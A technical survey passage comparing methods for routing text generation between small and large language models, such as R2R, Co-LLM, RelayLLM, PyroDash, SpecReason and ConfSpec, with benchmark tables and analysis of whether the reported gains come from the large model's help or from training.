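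R2R still scored 55 percent on AIME, against 57 percent for the large model alone. It failed 27 of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, mostly because the trace did not finish, which happened on 25 problems.

### What the router needs to learn

In *Roads to Roam (R2R)* (2025), a slide presentation of the work, Fu, Ge and colleagues compare four versions of the router on the same 60 AIME problems. One version learned to detect every difference between the models rather than only the divergent tokens, and two others had fewer inputs. The average number of active parameters per token measures how much each version used the large model.

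| Router learned to detect | Inputs | Active parameters, billions | AIME, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent tokens | Internal state, token, scores | 5.6 | 55 |
| All differences | Internal state, token, scores | 5.7 | 40 |
| Divergent tokens | Internal state, token | 5.8 | 47 |
| Divergent tokens | Internal state | 6.0 | 42 |

Training on all differences lowered accuracy by 15 points, or nine problems. At an almost equal budget, the router trained this way used many of its calls to the large model on neutral differences and had fewer left for the tokens that matter. A perfect router of this kind would match the large model's output exactly, because it would hand over every token on which the models differ, but it would need more calls. The comparison therefore supports the distinction between neutral and divergent tokens, at least when calls are scarce.

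Removing the scores lowered accuracy by eight points, even though the router still had the internal state from which the small model calculates them. That state in principle contains the same information, but a small network seems unable to reconstruct the small model's uncertainty well from it. So uncertainty remains one of the router's better clues, although the method aims to go beyond it. However, eight points is only five problems, and the further drop from 47 to 42 percent is three, so these two results are less certain than the effect of the training labels.

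The router uses the large model most often at the start and end of a thought, a stretch of reasoning that follows one idea, and less often once the reasoning is over and the final reply begins. This is probably because the first words of a thought set the approach, and the last ones determine whether to check the result, try something else or conclude. The reply mostly restates what the trace has already established. GlimpRouter targets much the same places, measuring entropy only at the first token of each step.

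### Greedy decoding

For simplicity, Fu and colleagues assume greedy choice in R2R's definitions, meaning that each model always picks its most probable token, but the labels depend on this assumption. Two models with the same distribution, 0.6 for "so" and 0.4 for "thus", always agree under greedy choice but differ 48 percent of the time if each samples its token independently.

Sampling also weakens the check on what follows. Under greedy choice, the large model has a single continuation from each token, so the verifier can directly compare the continuations from the two candidate tokens. Under sampling, each token has many possible continuations, and it might be harmless in nine of them but ruin the tenth, so the result may depend on which pair the verifier compares.

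Fu and colleagues later extended the method to sampling, where 8.0 percent of tokens were divergent, compared with 4.9 percent under greedy choice. A higher rate is expected, since sampling sometimes picks tokens that have a low probability under the small model. A router for sampled text probably has to call the large model more often to stay on the same path.

### Is the large model's path the right one?

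The verifier checks whether a sentence departs from the large model's reasoning, not whether that reasoning leads to a correct answer. On AIME, the large model alone fails on 43 percent of the problems, and a router that followed the verifier perfectly would reproduce those failures. Worse, where the small model would have avoided the large model's mistake, the procedure labels the small model's better token as divergent, which trains the router to have the large model replace it.

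Fu and colleagues accept following the large model's path as a compromise. They note that better mixed traces may exist off that path, but two models and n tokens give 2ⁿ possible sequences of choices, and testing each one requires generating an answer. Following a known path reduces the problem to one decision per token.

The compromise looks reasonable for a small model as weak as R2R's, because it will seldom be right where the large model is wrong. But R2R already scores almost as high as the large model, so a router that followed the large model's path more closely could add little to the score. It could reduce the number of calls to the large model, but a substantially higher score would need a different target.

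The assumption is weaker when the models are closer in ability. *GlimpRouter* paired Qwen3-4B with the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the mixed traces were more accurate than those of the large model alone. Qwen3-4B comes from a newer family and is strong for its size, so it may often have been right where the large model was wrong. R2R would have labeled many of its useful contributions as errors.

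### Learning from a reference text

One alternative is to compare both models with a text known to be good. Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, did this with a method called Co-LLM. At every token, the small model estimates a probability d that the large model should write it. Nobody labels the correct choice. It is a latent variable, a quantity that training has to infer from the text. The probability of the next token x is

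P(x) = (1 − d) · q(x) + d · p(x)

where q is the small model's distribution and p the large model's. Training adjusts d, along with the small model's own weights, to make the tokens of the reference text as probable as possible.

Suppose the next token in the reference text is "2", and the small model gives it a probability of 0.2 while the large model gives it 0.8. P("2") is 0.26 when d is 0.1 and 0.74 when d is 0.9, so training pushes d up. If the small model instead gives the token 0.9 and the large model gives it 0.6, training pushes d down. The small model therefore learns to defer where the large model predicts the reference text better, and it can learn not to defer where the large model is worse.

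The estimate of d is a weighted sum of the numbers in the small model's last internal state, converted to a probability, so the only new parameters are the weights. To set the initial weights, Shen and colleagues mark the tokens where the large model's top choice matches the reference text and the small model's does not. Letting training revise these first guesses worked better than keeping them fixed. After training, the large model writes a token whenever d exceeds a threshold tuned separately for each dataset.

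They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the small model and left the helper unchanged. For mathematics, the helper came from Llemma, a family of models trained on mathematical text. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on 200 GSM8K problems and 750 MATH problems.

| System | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 34.5 | 7.6 |
| Llemma 34B, not fine-tuned | 14.5 | 6.3 |
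| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 52.5 | 11.7 |
| Co-LLM with Llemma 7B | 40.0 | 17.2 |
| Co-LLM with Llemma 34B | 43.5 | 24.5 |

On MATH, the best pair scored twice as high as the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model and several times as high as either of its members alone. The helper's specialty seems to matter at least as much as its size, since a Llemma model no larger than the small model accounted for more than half the gain. But specialization does not always help. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, a medical helper with 70 billion parameters raised the average score from 33.0 to 35.6, but one with 7 billion lowered it to 31.4.

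Llemma 34B scored low on its own partly because of format, since it was not fine-tuned on the task. The fair comparison is therefore with the fine-tuned small model. These 2023 models also wrote short solutions, whereas the traces in the R2R tests ran to tens of thousands of tokens.

In Co-LLM, the small model seems to write the frame and hand over for the content, whereas R2R's handovers cluster where a thought begins or ends. In one Co-LLM example, the small model writes the template of a list and the large model fills in the facts. In another, the math model writes parts of a formula. The tasks may explain much of the difference, since writing a factual list depends more on knowledge than on choosing a direction for the reasoning.

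Co-LLM does not assume that the large model is right, but it does not separate divergent tokens from neutral ones. If the reference text contains "let's", training favors whichever model predicts "let's", although "let us" would do just as well. Training also scores each token based on the reference text before it, so it does not account for how a choice affects the rest of the answer.

### Learning from the final answer

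Reinforcement learning can take that effect into account by rewarding choices for their results. CITER, a framework from 2025, trains a router this way to prefer one of the two models at each token. The reward depends on the quality of the output and the computation used to produce it, so the router learns to reserve the large model for tokens critical to the result. R2R and Co-LLM don't account for computation in training but control it afterward with a threshold.

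*AlphaRouter*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that imitating the large model limits a router to that model's accuracy. It reports mixed traces that reach the right answer on problems where the large model fails.

To find such traces, AlphaRouter treats the answer as a series of decisions about which model writes next. Where the models diverge during training, it tries different continuations, which form a tree. Each finished continuation receives a reward based on its final answer, and these rewards train the router. The search takes a lot of compute but happens only during training, and in use the router produces a single trace.

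The main obstacle is credit assignment, or working out which decisions led to the result. If the models differ on a tenth of the tokens, a trace of 10,000 tokens contains about 1,000 disagreements but only one final answer to judge them by. A tree helps because its branches share everything up to the point where they split. Suppose three of four continuations from the small model's token reach a correct answer, but only one of four from the large model's token does. That is evidence for the small model's token at that point, whatever happened earlier. R2R would have compared the two sentences and, if their meanings differed, handed the token to the large model.

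This approach needs problems whose answers a program can check, and many continuations for each disagreement. R2R needs only one sentence per disagreement, and its labels don't require a known answer.

Mixed traces have been found to succeed where the large model fails, but to show that mixing helps, one would also have to give the large model the same number of attempts. A search that tries many traces will solve some problems by chance, whether or not it mixes models.

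A router may be unable to find good mixed traces even if they exist. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* constructs a worst case for choosing among fixed models token by token. An answer of T tokens earns almost the full reward of T if the choices in its first half follow one particular sequence, and only about half of that otherwise. At each point, the router's information includes how well each model is expected to do from the current text and from every possible next token. This information does not necessarily reveal a sequence whose value comes from combining the models.

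Real reasoning is probably more forgiving, since a trace can often recover from a poor choice. But AlphaRouter's router also has to work without the search after training. The paper's summary for general readers describes accuracy that approaches that of much larger models rather than surpassing it.

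## Letting the small model ask for help

Developers can train the small model to request help in its own text, rather than use an external entropy rule or router to determine when it should stop writing. The small model writes a short command, and the software running the two models then passes control to the large one. No second network has to check every token, and a request adds only the few tokens of the command. The large model only has to supply text, so the method also works with commercial models that don't provide their token probabilities.

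Without training, however, models are poor judges of when to ask. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models could answer a question alone or give up points to consult a helper. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1.5 points changed how often they asked by at most 6.6 percentage points, whereas models maximizing their expected score would have asked less often by 16 to 100 percentage points. The models tended to ask more when they were less confident, so training could strengthen this tendency.

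Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, gave small models a tool for sending a question to a larger adviser. Before training, the models often called the tool less on hard problems than on easy ones. Their questions were also poor. One model, working on a word problem that stated the price of a pen, sent the question "What is the cost of the pen?" The adviser had no way to find the price because it saw only the question, not the word problem.

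### SplitReason

In *SplitReason*, Akhauri, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to mark hard passages with a pair of tags. When the small model writes the opening tag, the large model takes over. The small model reads the large model's text in chunks of 64 tokens and takes back control when its own next token would be the closing tag.

To produce training examples, Akhauri and colleagues had a larger DeepSeek model read 18,000 mathematical reasoning traces and pick out the hardest fifth of each. They put tags around those passages and fine-tuned the small model on the tagged traces. This was not enough, because the small model offloaded less than 1 percent of its text and sometimes failed to take control back.

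The second stage was reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and each gets a reward. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward combined a correct final answer, correct formatting and a suitable amount of tagged text, with the ideal set at 40 percent, but the trained model offloaded about 5 percent.

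Neither stage used the large model. During reinforcement learning, the small model wrote the text between the tags. This keeps training compute low and lets any large model fill the role later, but it also means the reward never measured whether help improved an answer. The small model learned which passages another model rates as hard, and these may not be the ones where help would change the result.

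On the 2024 AIME, help from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still raised accuracy by 24 points at a large-model share of 1.35 percent and by 28.3 points at about 5 percent. The table gives the scores with three helpers at the higher share.

| Large model | Large model alone, % correct | With the small model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 31.3 | 44.0 |
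| 14 billion | 52.0 | 45.3 |
| 32 billion | 64.0 | 45.6 |

Surprisingly, the pair with the 8-billion-parameter helper did much better than either model alone, and a helper four times as large added only 1.6 points, or half a problem. If the gain came from the helper's better reasoning, a much better helper should have added more. Perhaps a passage from any other model helps the small one get out of a loop or an unproductive line of thought.

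Handing over 5 to 10 percent of the text at random also raised accuracy by up to 20 points. The learned requests handed over less text and scored 4 to 8 points higher than random placement, a difference of one to three problems on this exam, so most of the gain came from having some help at all.

### RelayLLM

In RelayLLM, from January 2026, the small model also specifies how much help it gets. Its command consists of an opening tag, a number and a closing tag. If the number is 300, the large model writes the next 300 tokens and control then returns automatically to the small model. The software removes the command from the text given to the large model, which was not trained on such commands, but leaves it in the small model's copy.

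A model that has never written the command can't learn from its consequences, so Huang and colleagues began with a warm-up. They had the small model write ordinary answers, inserted commands at random positions and fine-tuned the model on the result. The requested lengths ranged from one token to several thousand. This taught the model to write valid commands but not where to put them. Using the model's own text changed its usual style as little as possible.

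The small model then had to learn where to ask for help, through reinforcement learning. Unlike SplitReason, RelayLLM calls the large model during this stage, so the reward reflects the effect of the help. Huang and colleagues first removed questions that the large model answered correctly in fewer than half of ten attempts, because the small model would learn little from calling it on those. For each remaining question, the small model writes eight answers, and the reward depends on how the group did. Here ρ is the share of an answer that the large model wrote, from 0 to 1.

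| Case | Correct without help | Correct with help | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable alone: at least one answer is correct without a call | 1.5 | 1 − ρ | 0 |
| Solvable only with help: every correct answer used a call | | 1 − ρ | −1 if it made no call |
| Unsolved: no answer is correct | | | ρ |

The first case discourages needless calls, and the second discourages guessing when help was available and would have worked. The third rewards a failed answer if the small model called the large one.

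That last reward is small, since ρ is usually around 0.01, but it can have a large effect because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If all eight answers are wrong and only two of them used the large model, each with a share of 0.01, those two get the same push as two correct answers would in a group where the other six got nothing. This strongly encourages the small model to ask for help on questions it cannot solve, which is sensible because the large model can usually solve the questions that remain after filtering. When Huang and colleagues dropped this reward, the large model's share fell from 1.07 to 0.65 percent and average accuracy fell by two points. Dropping the bonus for independent success instead raised the share to 4.10 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged.

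The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, again with extended reasoning switched off. It includes the external router CITER for comparison.

| System | Average, % correct | Large-model share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 42.50 | 0 |
| Small model after ordinary GRPO | 44.06 | 0 |
| CITER | 46.81 | 1.34 |
| RelayLLM, reward of correctness minus ρ | 49.30 | 0.43 |
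| RelayLLM, three-case reward | 49.52 | 1.07 |
| Large model alone | 54.12 | 100 |

RelayLLM closed 60 percent of the gap between the two models while the large one wrote about one token in a hundred. Its elaborate reward improved accuracy only slightly over a simpler one, correctness minus the large model's share of the tokens, which led to less than half as much help. The benefit varied by benchmark. On OlympiadBench, RelayLLM beat ordinary GRPO by almost 11 points and came close to the large model. On the 2024 AIME, it beat GRPO by less than two points and remained more than seven points below the large model.

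Letting the model choose the length of each call mainly saved tokens. When Huang and colleagues retrained it to request a fixed number every time, calls of 100 tokens gave the same accuracy as the model's own choices, at a share of 2.87 percent. Calls of 500 tokens raised accuracy to 51.17 percent at a share of 5.37 percent, so the lengths the model chose were a little too short for the best score.

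Rewarding a correct final answer can also reward bad reasoning. In one published example, an AIME problem, the task is to find the sum of the squares of a list of positive integers. The integers add up to 30, their only most frequent number is 9, and their median is a whole number that is not in the list. The small model requests 300 tokens, the large model tries several lists, and the final answer is based on 1, 3, 8, 9 and 9. That list is invalid because it contains its median, 8. But its squares add up to 236, as do those of the valid list 5, 7, 9 and 9, so the answer counts as correct. In training, such a trace would have earned the full reward for a correct answer with help.

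### PyroDash

In *PyroDash*, published in July 2026, the small model starts every answer and can request help by writing a special token. The large model then takes over and finishes the answer, so there can be only one request per question. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose a single takeover partly because a commercial provider may charge for rereading the whole trace at every call.

In one example, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and it yields seven lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. The question is when the tree begins to make money. The small model works out a yearly profit of $7.50, then requests that the large model take over. The large model finds that the tree breaks even in year 12 and first makes money in year 13. The example shows how the mechanism works, but the small model could probably have done the last step itself.

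The small model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and the large one GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. To build the training data, Lyu and colleagues ran the small model on a collection of questions. Those it answered correctly counted as easy. For those it got wrong, they had the large model write a short chain of reasoning to the known answer, and they inserted between one and four request tokens into it. Training then had three stages:

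1. The small model learns a representation of the new token. It starts from the average of the representations of periods, line breaks and end-of-text markers, since those are natural places to stop.
2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to finish easy questions alone and to write the request token on hard ones. A second set of examples, without the instructions that permit requests, preserves its ordinary behavior.
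3. GRPO runs complete answers, including real takeovers by the large model, and adjusts when the small model makes a request.

The reward in the third stage is

R = a − λ · C / C₀

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the cost of the joint answer, and C₀ is what the large model would have cost on the same question alone. After a takeover, the joint cost is

C = (s + f) · T + d · U

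where T is the number of tokens the small model wrote and U the number the large one wrote. The prices per token are s for the small model's writing, f for the large model's reading and d for its writing. The small model's text appears at two prices because the large model has to read it.

The weight λ sets how much a takeover must improve the chance of a correct answer to be worthwhile. Suppose a takeover costs 90 percent as much as using the large model alone, and finishing without help costs 3 percent as much. With λ at 0.6, the extra cost lowers the reward by 0.52, so the takeover is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 52 percentage points. With λ at 0.05, the required increase is only about four points.

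The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Each model could write at most 8,192 tokens per answer, with extended reasoning switched on.

| System | Average, % correct | Problems with a takeover, % | Large-model share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 28.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Small model after stages 1 and 2 | 46.25 | 0 | 0 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.6 | 54.55 | 1.2 | 1.90 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.2 | 54.91 | 2.6 | 3.18 |
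| PyroDash, λ = 0.1 | 55.29 | 5.8 | 8.19 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.05 | 64.04 | 97.5 | 95.34 |
| Large model alone | 57.68 | 0 | 100 |

In these experiments, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the share of problems the small model handed over from nearly all to about one in seventeen. That sharp drop may be a failure of training. The policy trained at 0.05 cost about 80 percent as much as the large model alone, and the one trained at 0.1 about 10 percent. With λ set to 0.1 for both, their average rewards are roughly 0.56 and 0.54, so the policy trained at 0.05 does better even on the reward the other was trained to maximize. The small model trained at 0.1 may have stopped asking for help early in training, which left it few chances to learn when asking is useful.

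At the lowest λ, the pair beat the large model alone by more than six points, even though the large model wrote 95 percent of the pair's text. The output limit may explain this, since a joint answer can use up to 8,192 tokens from each model. A concise opening by the small model may also lead the large one to finish sooner.

### Learning which requests help

RelayLLM and PyroDash give one reward to a whole answer, so they face the same credit-assignment problem as AlphaRouter. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, identify this problem in models that learn to use tools. They train a critic, a network that learns from the model's own attempts where the model knows enough and where it needs help, so that each stretch of the answer can get its own credit or blame. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory, the version trained with a critic used tools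 53 percent less often than one trained with a conventional method and was 9.8 points more accurate.

Finer credit also seems to improve requests to a large model. In *EdgeWise* (2026), a small model carries out computer tasks through a command line and can delegate single steps to GPT-5.5. With token-level credit, 43 percent of the delegated steps wrote or edited files, compared with 29 percent without it, when more of the calls went to reading and searching. Writing and editing are more likely to need the stronger model. With token-level credit, the small model also delegated less often and completed more tasks.

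Kim and colleagues directly rewarded the decision to ask for help. Their small model, Qwen2.5-7B, first attempted each training problem 16 times without help. It then earned a reward for calling the adviser on problems it had solved at most 12 times, and for not calling it on the rest. After training, it called the adviser on 20 percent of MATH-500 problems and 85 percent of AIME problems. The correlation between a problem's difficulty and the call rate rose from −0.32 to 0.75.

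The reward covered only whether to call, not when, but the model still tended to call earlier on harder mathematics problems. On programming problems, it nearly always wrote a complete candidate program before asking for help. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model may be better at judging a program than at writing a correct one. If so, a good time to ask is after an attempt, when the model has something to judge.

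These labels measure whether the small model needs help, not whether calling the large model would help. If both models always fail a problem, it is still labelled as one where the small model should call, although the call achieves nothing. RelayLLM's filter removes most such problems from training, but they will still come up when the small model is in use.

### Better help or better training?

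All three schemes train the small model, and training can improve it even if it never asks for help. Comparing the trained pair with the untrained small model therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the large model's help.

In PyroDash, the large model's help can account for very little of the improvement. At λ = 0.6, the large model took over in about 1.2 percent of problems. Even if every takeover had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the average score would have risen by only about one point. (The limit is still close to one point when we account for the benchmarks' different sizes, their equal weight in the average, and the concentration of takeovers in the two AIME sets.) The trained small model would therefore score at least about 53 percent without help. Of the 26 points between the untrained model and the full system, about 25 come from training.

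Lyu and colleagues credit the third stage with gains beyond supervised training, but they support this with the λ = 0.05 policy, which hands nearly everything to the large model. The λ = 0.6 policy is better evidence because it scored eight points higher than the supervised model while hardly using the large one. Reinforcement learning must therefore have improved the small model's own answers by about seven points.

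Most of what the small model learned may have been to finish within the token limit. On the 2024 AIME, the untrained model wrote 7.81 million tokens over 960 answers, an average of about 8,100 per answer. The limit was 8,192, so nearly every answer must have hit it. The model scored 4.7 percent. After training at λ = 0.6, its average fell to about 4,900 tokens, and the small and large models together scored 42.4 percent. On GSM8K, the small model's output fell from 5.2 million tokens to 0.32 million. Training favored brevity at two stages, since the supervised examples were concise and the reward also penalized the small model's own tokens.

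The limit is unusually tight for this model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, rated Qwen3.5-4B the most capable model under 5 billion parameters but noted that it used more than 200 million tokens to complete the firm's tests. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 4B* page lists a native context of 262,144 tokens. The limit also lowered the large model's scores. In PyroDash, it scored 41 percent on the 2025 AIME and 47 percent on the 2024 exam, whereas Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page lists 99.2 percent on the 2026 exam. Differences between the yearly exams are unlikely to explain so large a gap. With a looser limit, both models would probably score far higher alone, and PyroDash's advantage over the untrained small model could shrink considerably.

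With RelayLLM, by contrast, most of the gain appears to depend on the large model's help. Ordinary GRPO added only 1.6 points to the small model's accuracy, and RelayLLM scored 5.5 points more than that. When Huang and colleagues blocked their trained model from calling the large one, accuracy fell from 66.8 to 60.3 percent on the four easier benchmarks and from 15.0 to 11.9 percent on the two AIME sets. Without calls, the model averages 44.2 percent over all six, almost the same as the GRPO model, so about three-quarters of the total gain disappears.

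CITER gives a third estimate. It trains a router rather than the small model, so its 4.3-point gain over the small model presumably comes only from the large model's help. By all three estimates, help adds between 4 and 5.5 points for this pair of models.

The results outside mathematics are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues trained the small model only on mathematics and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. It scored 46.9 percent before this training, 49.8 after GRPO and 59.0 with RelayLLM. A model can't learn law or biology from practice in mathematics, so most of RelayLLM's nine-point gain over GRPO probably came from the large model.

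In RelayLLM, the large model generated little more than 1 percent of the tokens, while in PyroDash it took over in little more than 1 percent of the problems. These percentages are not comparable, because 1 percent of tokens can be spread over most of the problems and change the course of each.

| System | Untrained small model, % correct | Trained, without help | Trained, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
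| SplitReason, 5 percent share | 17.3 | No improvement | 45.6 |
| RelayLLM, three-case reward | 42.5 | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.6 | 28.4 | At least 53, inferred from the number of takeovers | 54.6 |

The blocked tests for SplitReason and RelayLLM may exaggerate the value of help. A model that has learned to ask for help at hard points did not train to continue without it, so blocking the command may make it worse than a model that never learned to ask. In RelayLLM, even a helper with 0.6 billion parameters, smaller than the 1.7-billion-parameter model asking for help, gave better results than no helper. The weaker model is unlikely to have supplied better reasoning, so some of the loss in the blocked test probably comes from blocking a command the model had learned to use. The GRPO baseline avoids this problem but has another, because it trained on all the questions while RelayLLM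 trained only on those that passed the filter.

The missing comparison is with a small model that gets the same training but never gets help. For RelayLLM, this model would be trained with GRPO on the filtered questions for the same number of steps. For PyroDash, it would get the same concise examples and the same penalty for the small model's tokens, but no request token. Both models should then run with an output limit that lets nearly all answers finish. The difference between each model and its full system would be the gain from help.

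A second test could show which calls produce that gain. At each request, the researchers would continue the same trace many times with the large model and many times with the small model from the control. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for tools in general, between a model's apparent belief that a call will be useful and the improvement the call brings. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether PyroDash's requests come at the points where the small model's reasoning becomes unreliable.

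## Handing over whole steps

Many handoff schemes pass control a whole step at a time, and most treat a blank line as the end of a step. Whole steps are easier to check than single tokens, because a token such as "so" or "=" is neither right nor wrong by itself. *SSR* (2025), which checks drafts one step at a time, argues that correctness in mathematics is usually a property of a complete logical step.

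A judge can also assess a step by its meaning. *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a step is useful for the insight it adds, which can be worded in many ways. *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025, a different group from R2R's) notes that the chance of a whole draft matching exactly falls exponentially as the draft grows, which makes exact matching impractical for whole steps. If each token matches with probability 0.9, a 50-token step matches in full about once in 200 tries.

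Handing over whole steps also means fewer switches between models. In *RelayGen*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) timed R2R on five AIME problems with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The large model wrote only 19 percent of the tokens, yet the pair ran 1.30 times as fast as the large model alone. Song and colleagues attribute the small speedup to running the router at every token and to the constant switching.

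### A reward model as the judge

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, give the decision to a process reward model, a network that scores single steps of reasoning. Their method, RSD, repeats three operations:

1. The small model drafts a step.
2. The reward model reads the draft and scores it from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0.7, the draft stands. Otherwise the large model writes the step itself, starting from the text before the draft.

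Liao and colleagues prove that a hard threshold like this gives the highest expected score for a fixed limit on how often the large model may write. The mixed trace can score higher than one written entirely by the large model. Suppose half of the small model's drafts score 0.9 and half score 0.3, while the large model's steps average 0.8. Keeping the good drafts and replacing the bad ones gives an average of 0.85. Whether the answers also improve depends on how well the scores track correctness.

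With Qwen2.5-Math models of 7 and 72 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, RSD scored 88.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 85.6 for the large model alone. It used less than a quarter as much computation, including the reward model's. But MATH-500 is easy for this pair. The small model alone scored 83.2, and a majority vote over 64 of its answers also reached 88.0. The averages over six benchmarks are better evidence that the handoffs helped: RSD scored 72.7 percent, the large model 71.8, majority voting 69.8 and the small model alone 65.3.

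Reward models can fail badly on material unlike their training data. Liao and colleagues tested RSD on GPQA-Diamond using general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the pair scored 20.2 percent, below both the large model alone (28.8 percent) and guessing (25 percent). A smaller reward model from the same series did better, bringing the pair's score to 31.3 percent.

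No process reward model could be found for open-ended instructions, so the pair was tested with a reward model meant for whole answers. On AlpacaEval, which compares a system's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the small model won 7.1 percent of comparisons, the large model 24.5 percent and the pair 18.9 percent.

### The large model as the judge

SpecReason uses the large model to judge the small model's steps, so it needs no third model. After each drafted step, the large model answers a short prompt by rating the step's usefulness with a single digit from 0 to 9. SpecReason keeps steps that score 7 or more, and the large model rewrites those that score lower. Each check adds about 70 tokens of prefill, which takes about as long as generating one or two tokens.

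Pan and colleagues paired two small models of 1.5 billion parameters with two large ones of 32 billion and tested the pairs on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The pairs ran 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large models alone and were 0.4 to 9.0 percent more accurate. However, every answer had to fit within 8,192 tokens. Pan and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to the small models' shorter traces, which let the pairs reach an answer before the limit more often.

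SpecReason's accuracy gain became a large loss when the models had more tokens to reason with. *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) retested SpecReason with the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek models and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The large model alone scored 68.5 percent on the 2024 AIME. At a threshold of 7, SpecReason scored 38.3 percent and ran 1.54 times as fast as the large model alone. At a threshold of 9, it scored 60.2 percent but ran slower than the large model alone.

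*SSR* reports another retest, with QwQ-32B as the large model and the original 8,192-token limit. At a threshold of 7, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.3 to 76.0 percent, while the time per question fell from 70 to 19 seconds. Developers of rival methods ran both retests and had little reason to tune SpecReason carefully, but both groups found that its usual threshold accepts too many bad steps from a weak small model.

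The grades are inconsistent. In *TrigReason*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four large models grade the same traces, and the average grades ranged from 1.87 to 8.93. On three AIME problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model can solve, QwQ-32B rejected 50 to 81 percent of the steps in the smaller model's traces that ended in the right answer. It also rejected up to 64 percent of the steps it had written itself.

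Some of those rejections may have been correct, since a trace can contain poor steps and still reach the right answer. But if the large model would reject most of its own steps, having it rewrite a draft cannot improve the grade much. *SSR* used the same two models and the same threshold, yet only about 20 percent of its steps scored below 7. The rejection rate evidently depends on the prompt and the problems, so a threshold that works in one setting may be far too strict or too lenient in another.

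The large model also spends time and computation reading every draft, even the ones it accepts. This overhead is small if both models share a processor, but much larger if the small model runs on a user's device and the large one is a paid online service. Zhao and colleagues measured the second kind of setup with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the large model, and found that SpecReason took 22 percent longer and cost 42 percent more than the large model alone.

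### Letting the small model judge first

ConfSpec changes the question. Its judge has two versions of a step and decides whether they mean the same, which is easier than deciding whether a single step is good. R2R's verifier makes a similar comparison when it labels training data, but ConfSpec makes it while answering:

1. The small model drafts five steps in a row.
2. The large model writes its own version of all five in parallel.
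3. The small model compares each pair and answers yes or no. If it gives its answer a probability of at least 0.9, the answer stands. Otherwise the large model makes the comparison.
4. The system keeps the drafts up to the first rejection and discards the others.

On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model agreed with the 32-billion-parameter one in 56 percent of comparisons. The smaller model's confidence was at least 0.9 in 61 percent of comparisons, and in those the two models agreed 81 percent of the time. The table shows how the choice of judge affected results on the 2024 AIME, with the same models and a limit of 32,000 tokens.

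| Who compares the two versions | AIME, % correct | Speed relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model always | 35.9 | 2.34 |
| Small model if at least 0.8 confident | 49.4 | 1.94 |
| Small model if at least 0.9 confident | 68.8 | 1.73 |
| Small model if at least 0.95 confident | 68.5 | 1.54 |
| Large model always | 68.8 | 1.42 |
| No drafts, large model alone | 68.5 | 1.00 |

At 0.9, the small model's judgments saved time without visibly reducing accuracy, but at 0.8 accuracy fell by 19 points. A developer with a different pair of models would have to find the value at which accuracy drops sharply before relying on the method.

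ConfSpec saves time by having the large model write several steps at once, but it doesn't reduce computation. The large model still writes a version of every drafted step, including those that follow a rejected step, so it does about as much work as it would alone, or more. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, ConfSpec averaged 1.30 times the large model's speed over five benchmarks. Ordinary speculative decoding reached 1.37 times without changing the output distribution, and the two methods together reached 1.65 times. Lookahead Reasoning, which uses a separate model as the judge, averaged 1.20 times.

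*GlimpRouter* uses the small model's entropy at the first token of each step to decide which model writes that step. If the entropy is above a threshold, the large model writes the whole step, so a handoff wastes at most one drafted token. The large model always writes the final answer.

According to *GlimpRouter*, a step's first token is a better signal of when to hand over than an average over the whole step, because most tokens in a step are routine and averaging hides the few uncertain ones. In over 10 million tokens of reasoning, the small model's steps were less similar to the large model's, in both wording and meaning, when first-token entropy was higher.

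*GlimpRouter* also compares several judges on the same two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. One is *SpecCoT*, by Shi, Zhu and colleagues, in which the large model sets the direction and the small one drafts several candidates for each step. Another, the random method, picks a model for each step by chance.

| Method | AIME 2024, % correct | Seconds | LiveCodeBench v5, % correct | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
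| Small model alone | 48.3 | 99 | 47.9 | 100 |
| Random | 56.7 | 134 | 51.2 | 147 |
| GlimpRouter | 60.8 | 145 | 52.7 | 162 |
| SpecReason | 60.0 | 160 | 51.5 | 213 |
| SpecCoT | 58.3 | 161 | 51.1 | 195 |
| RSD | 59.2 | 167 | 51.1 | 209 |
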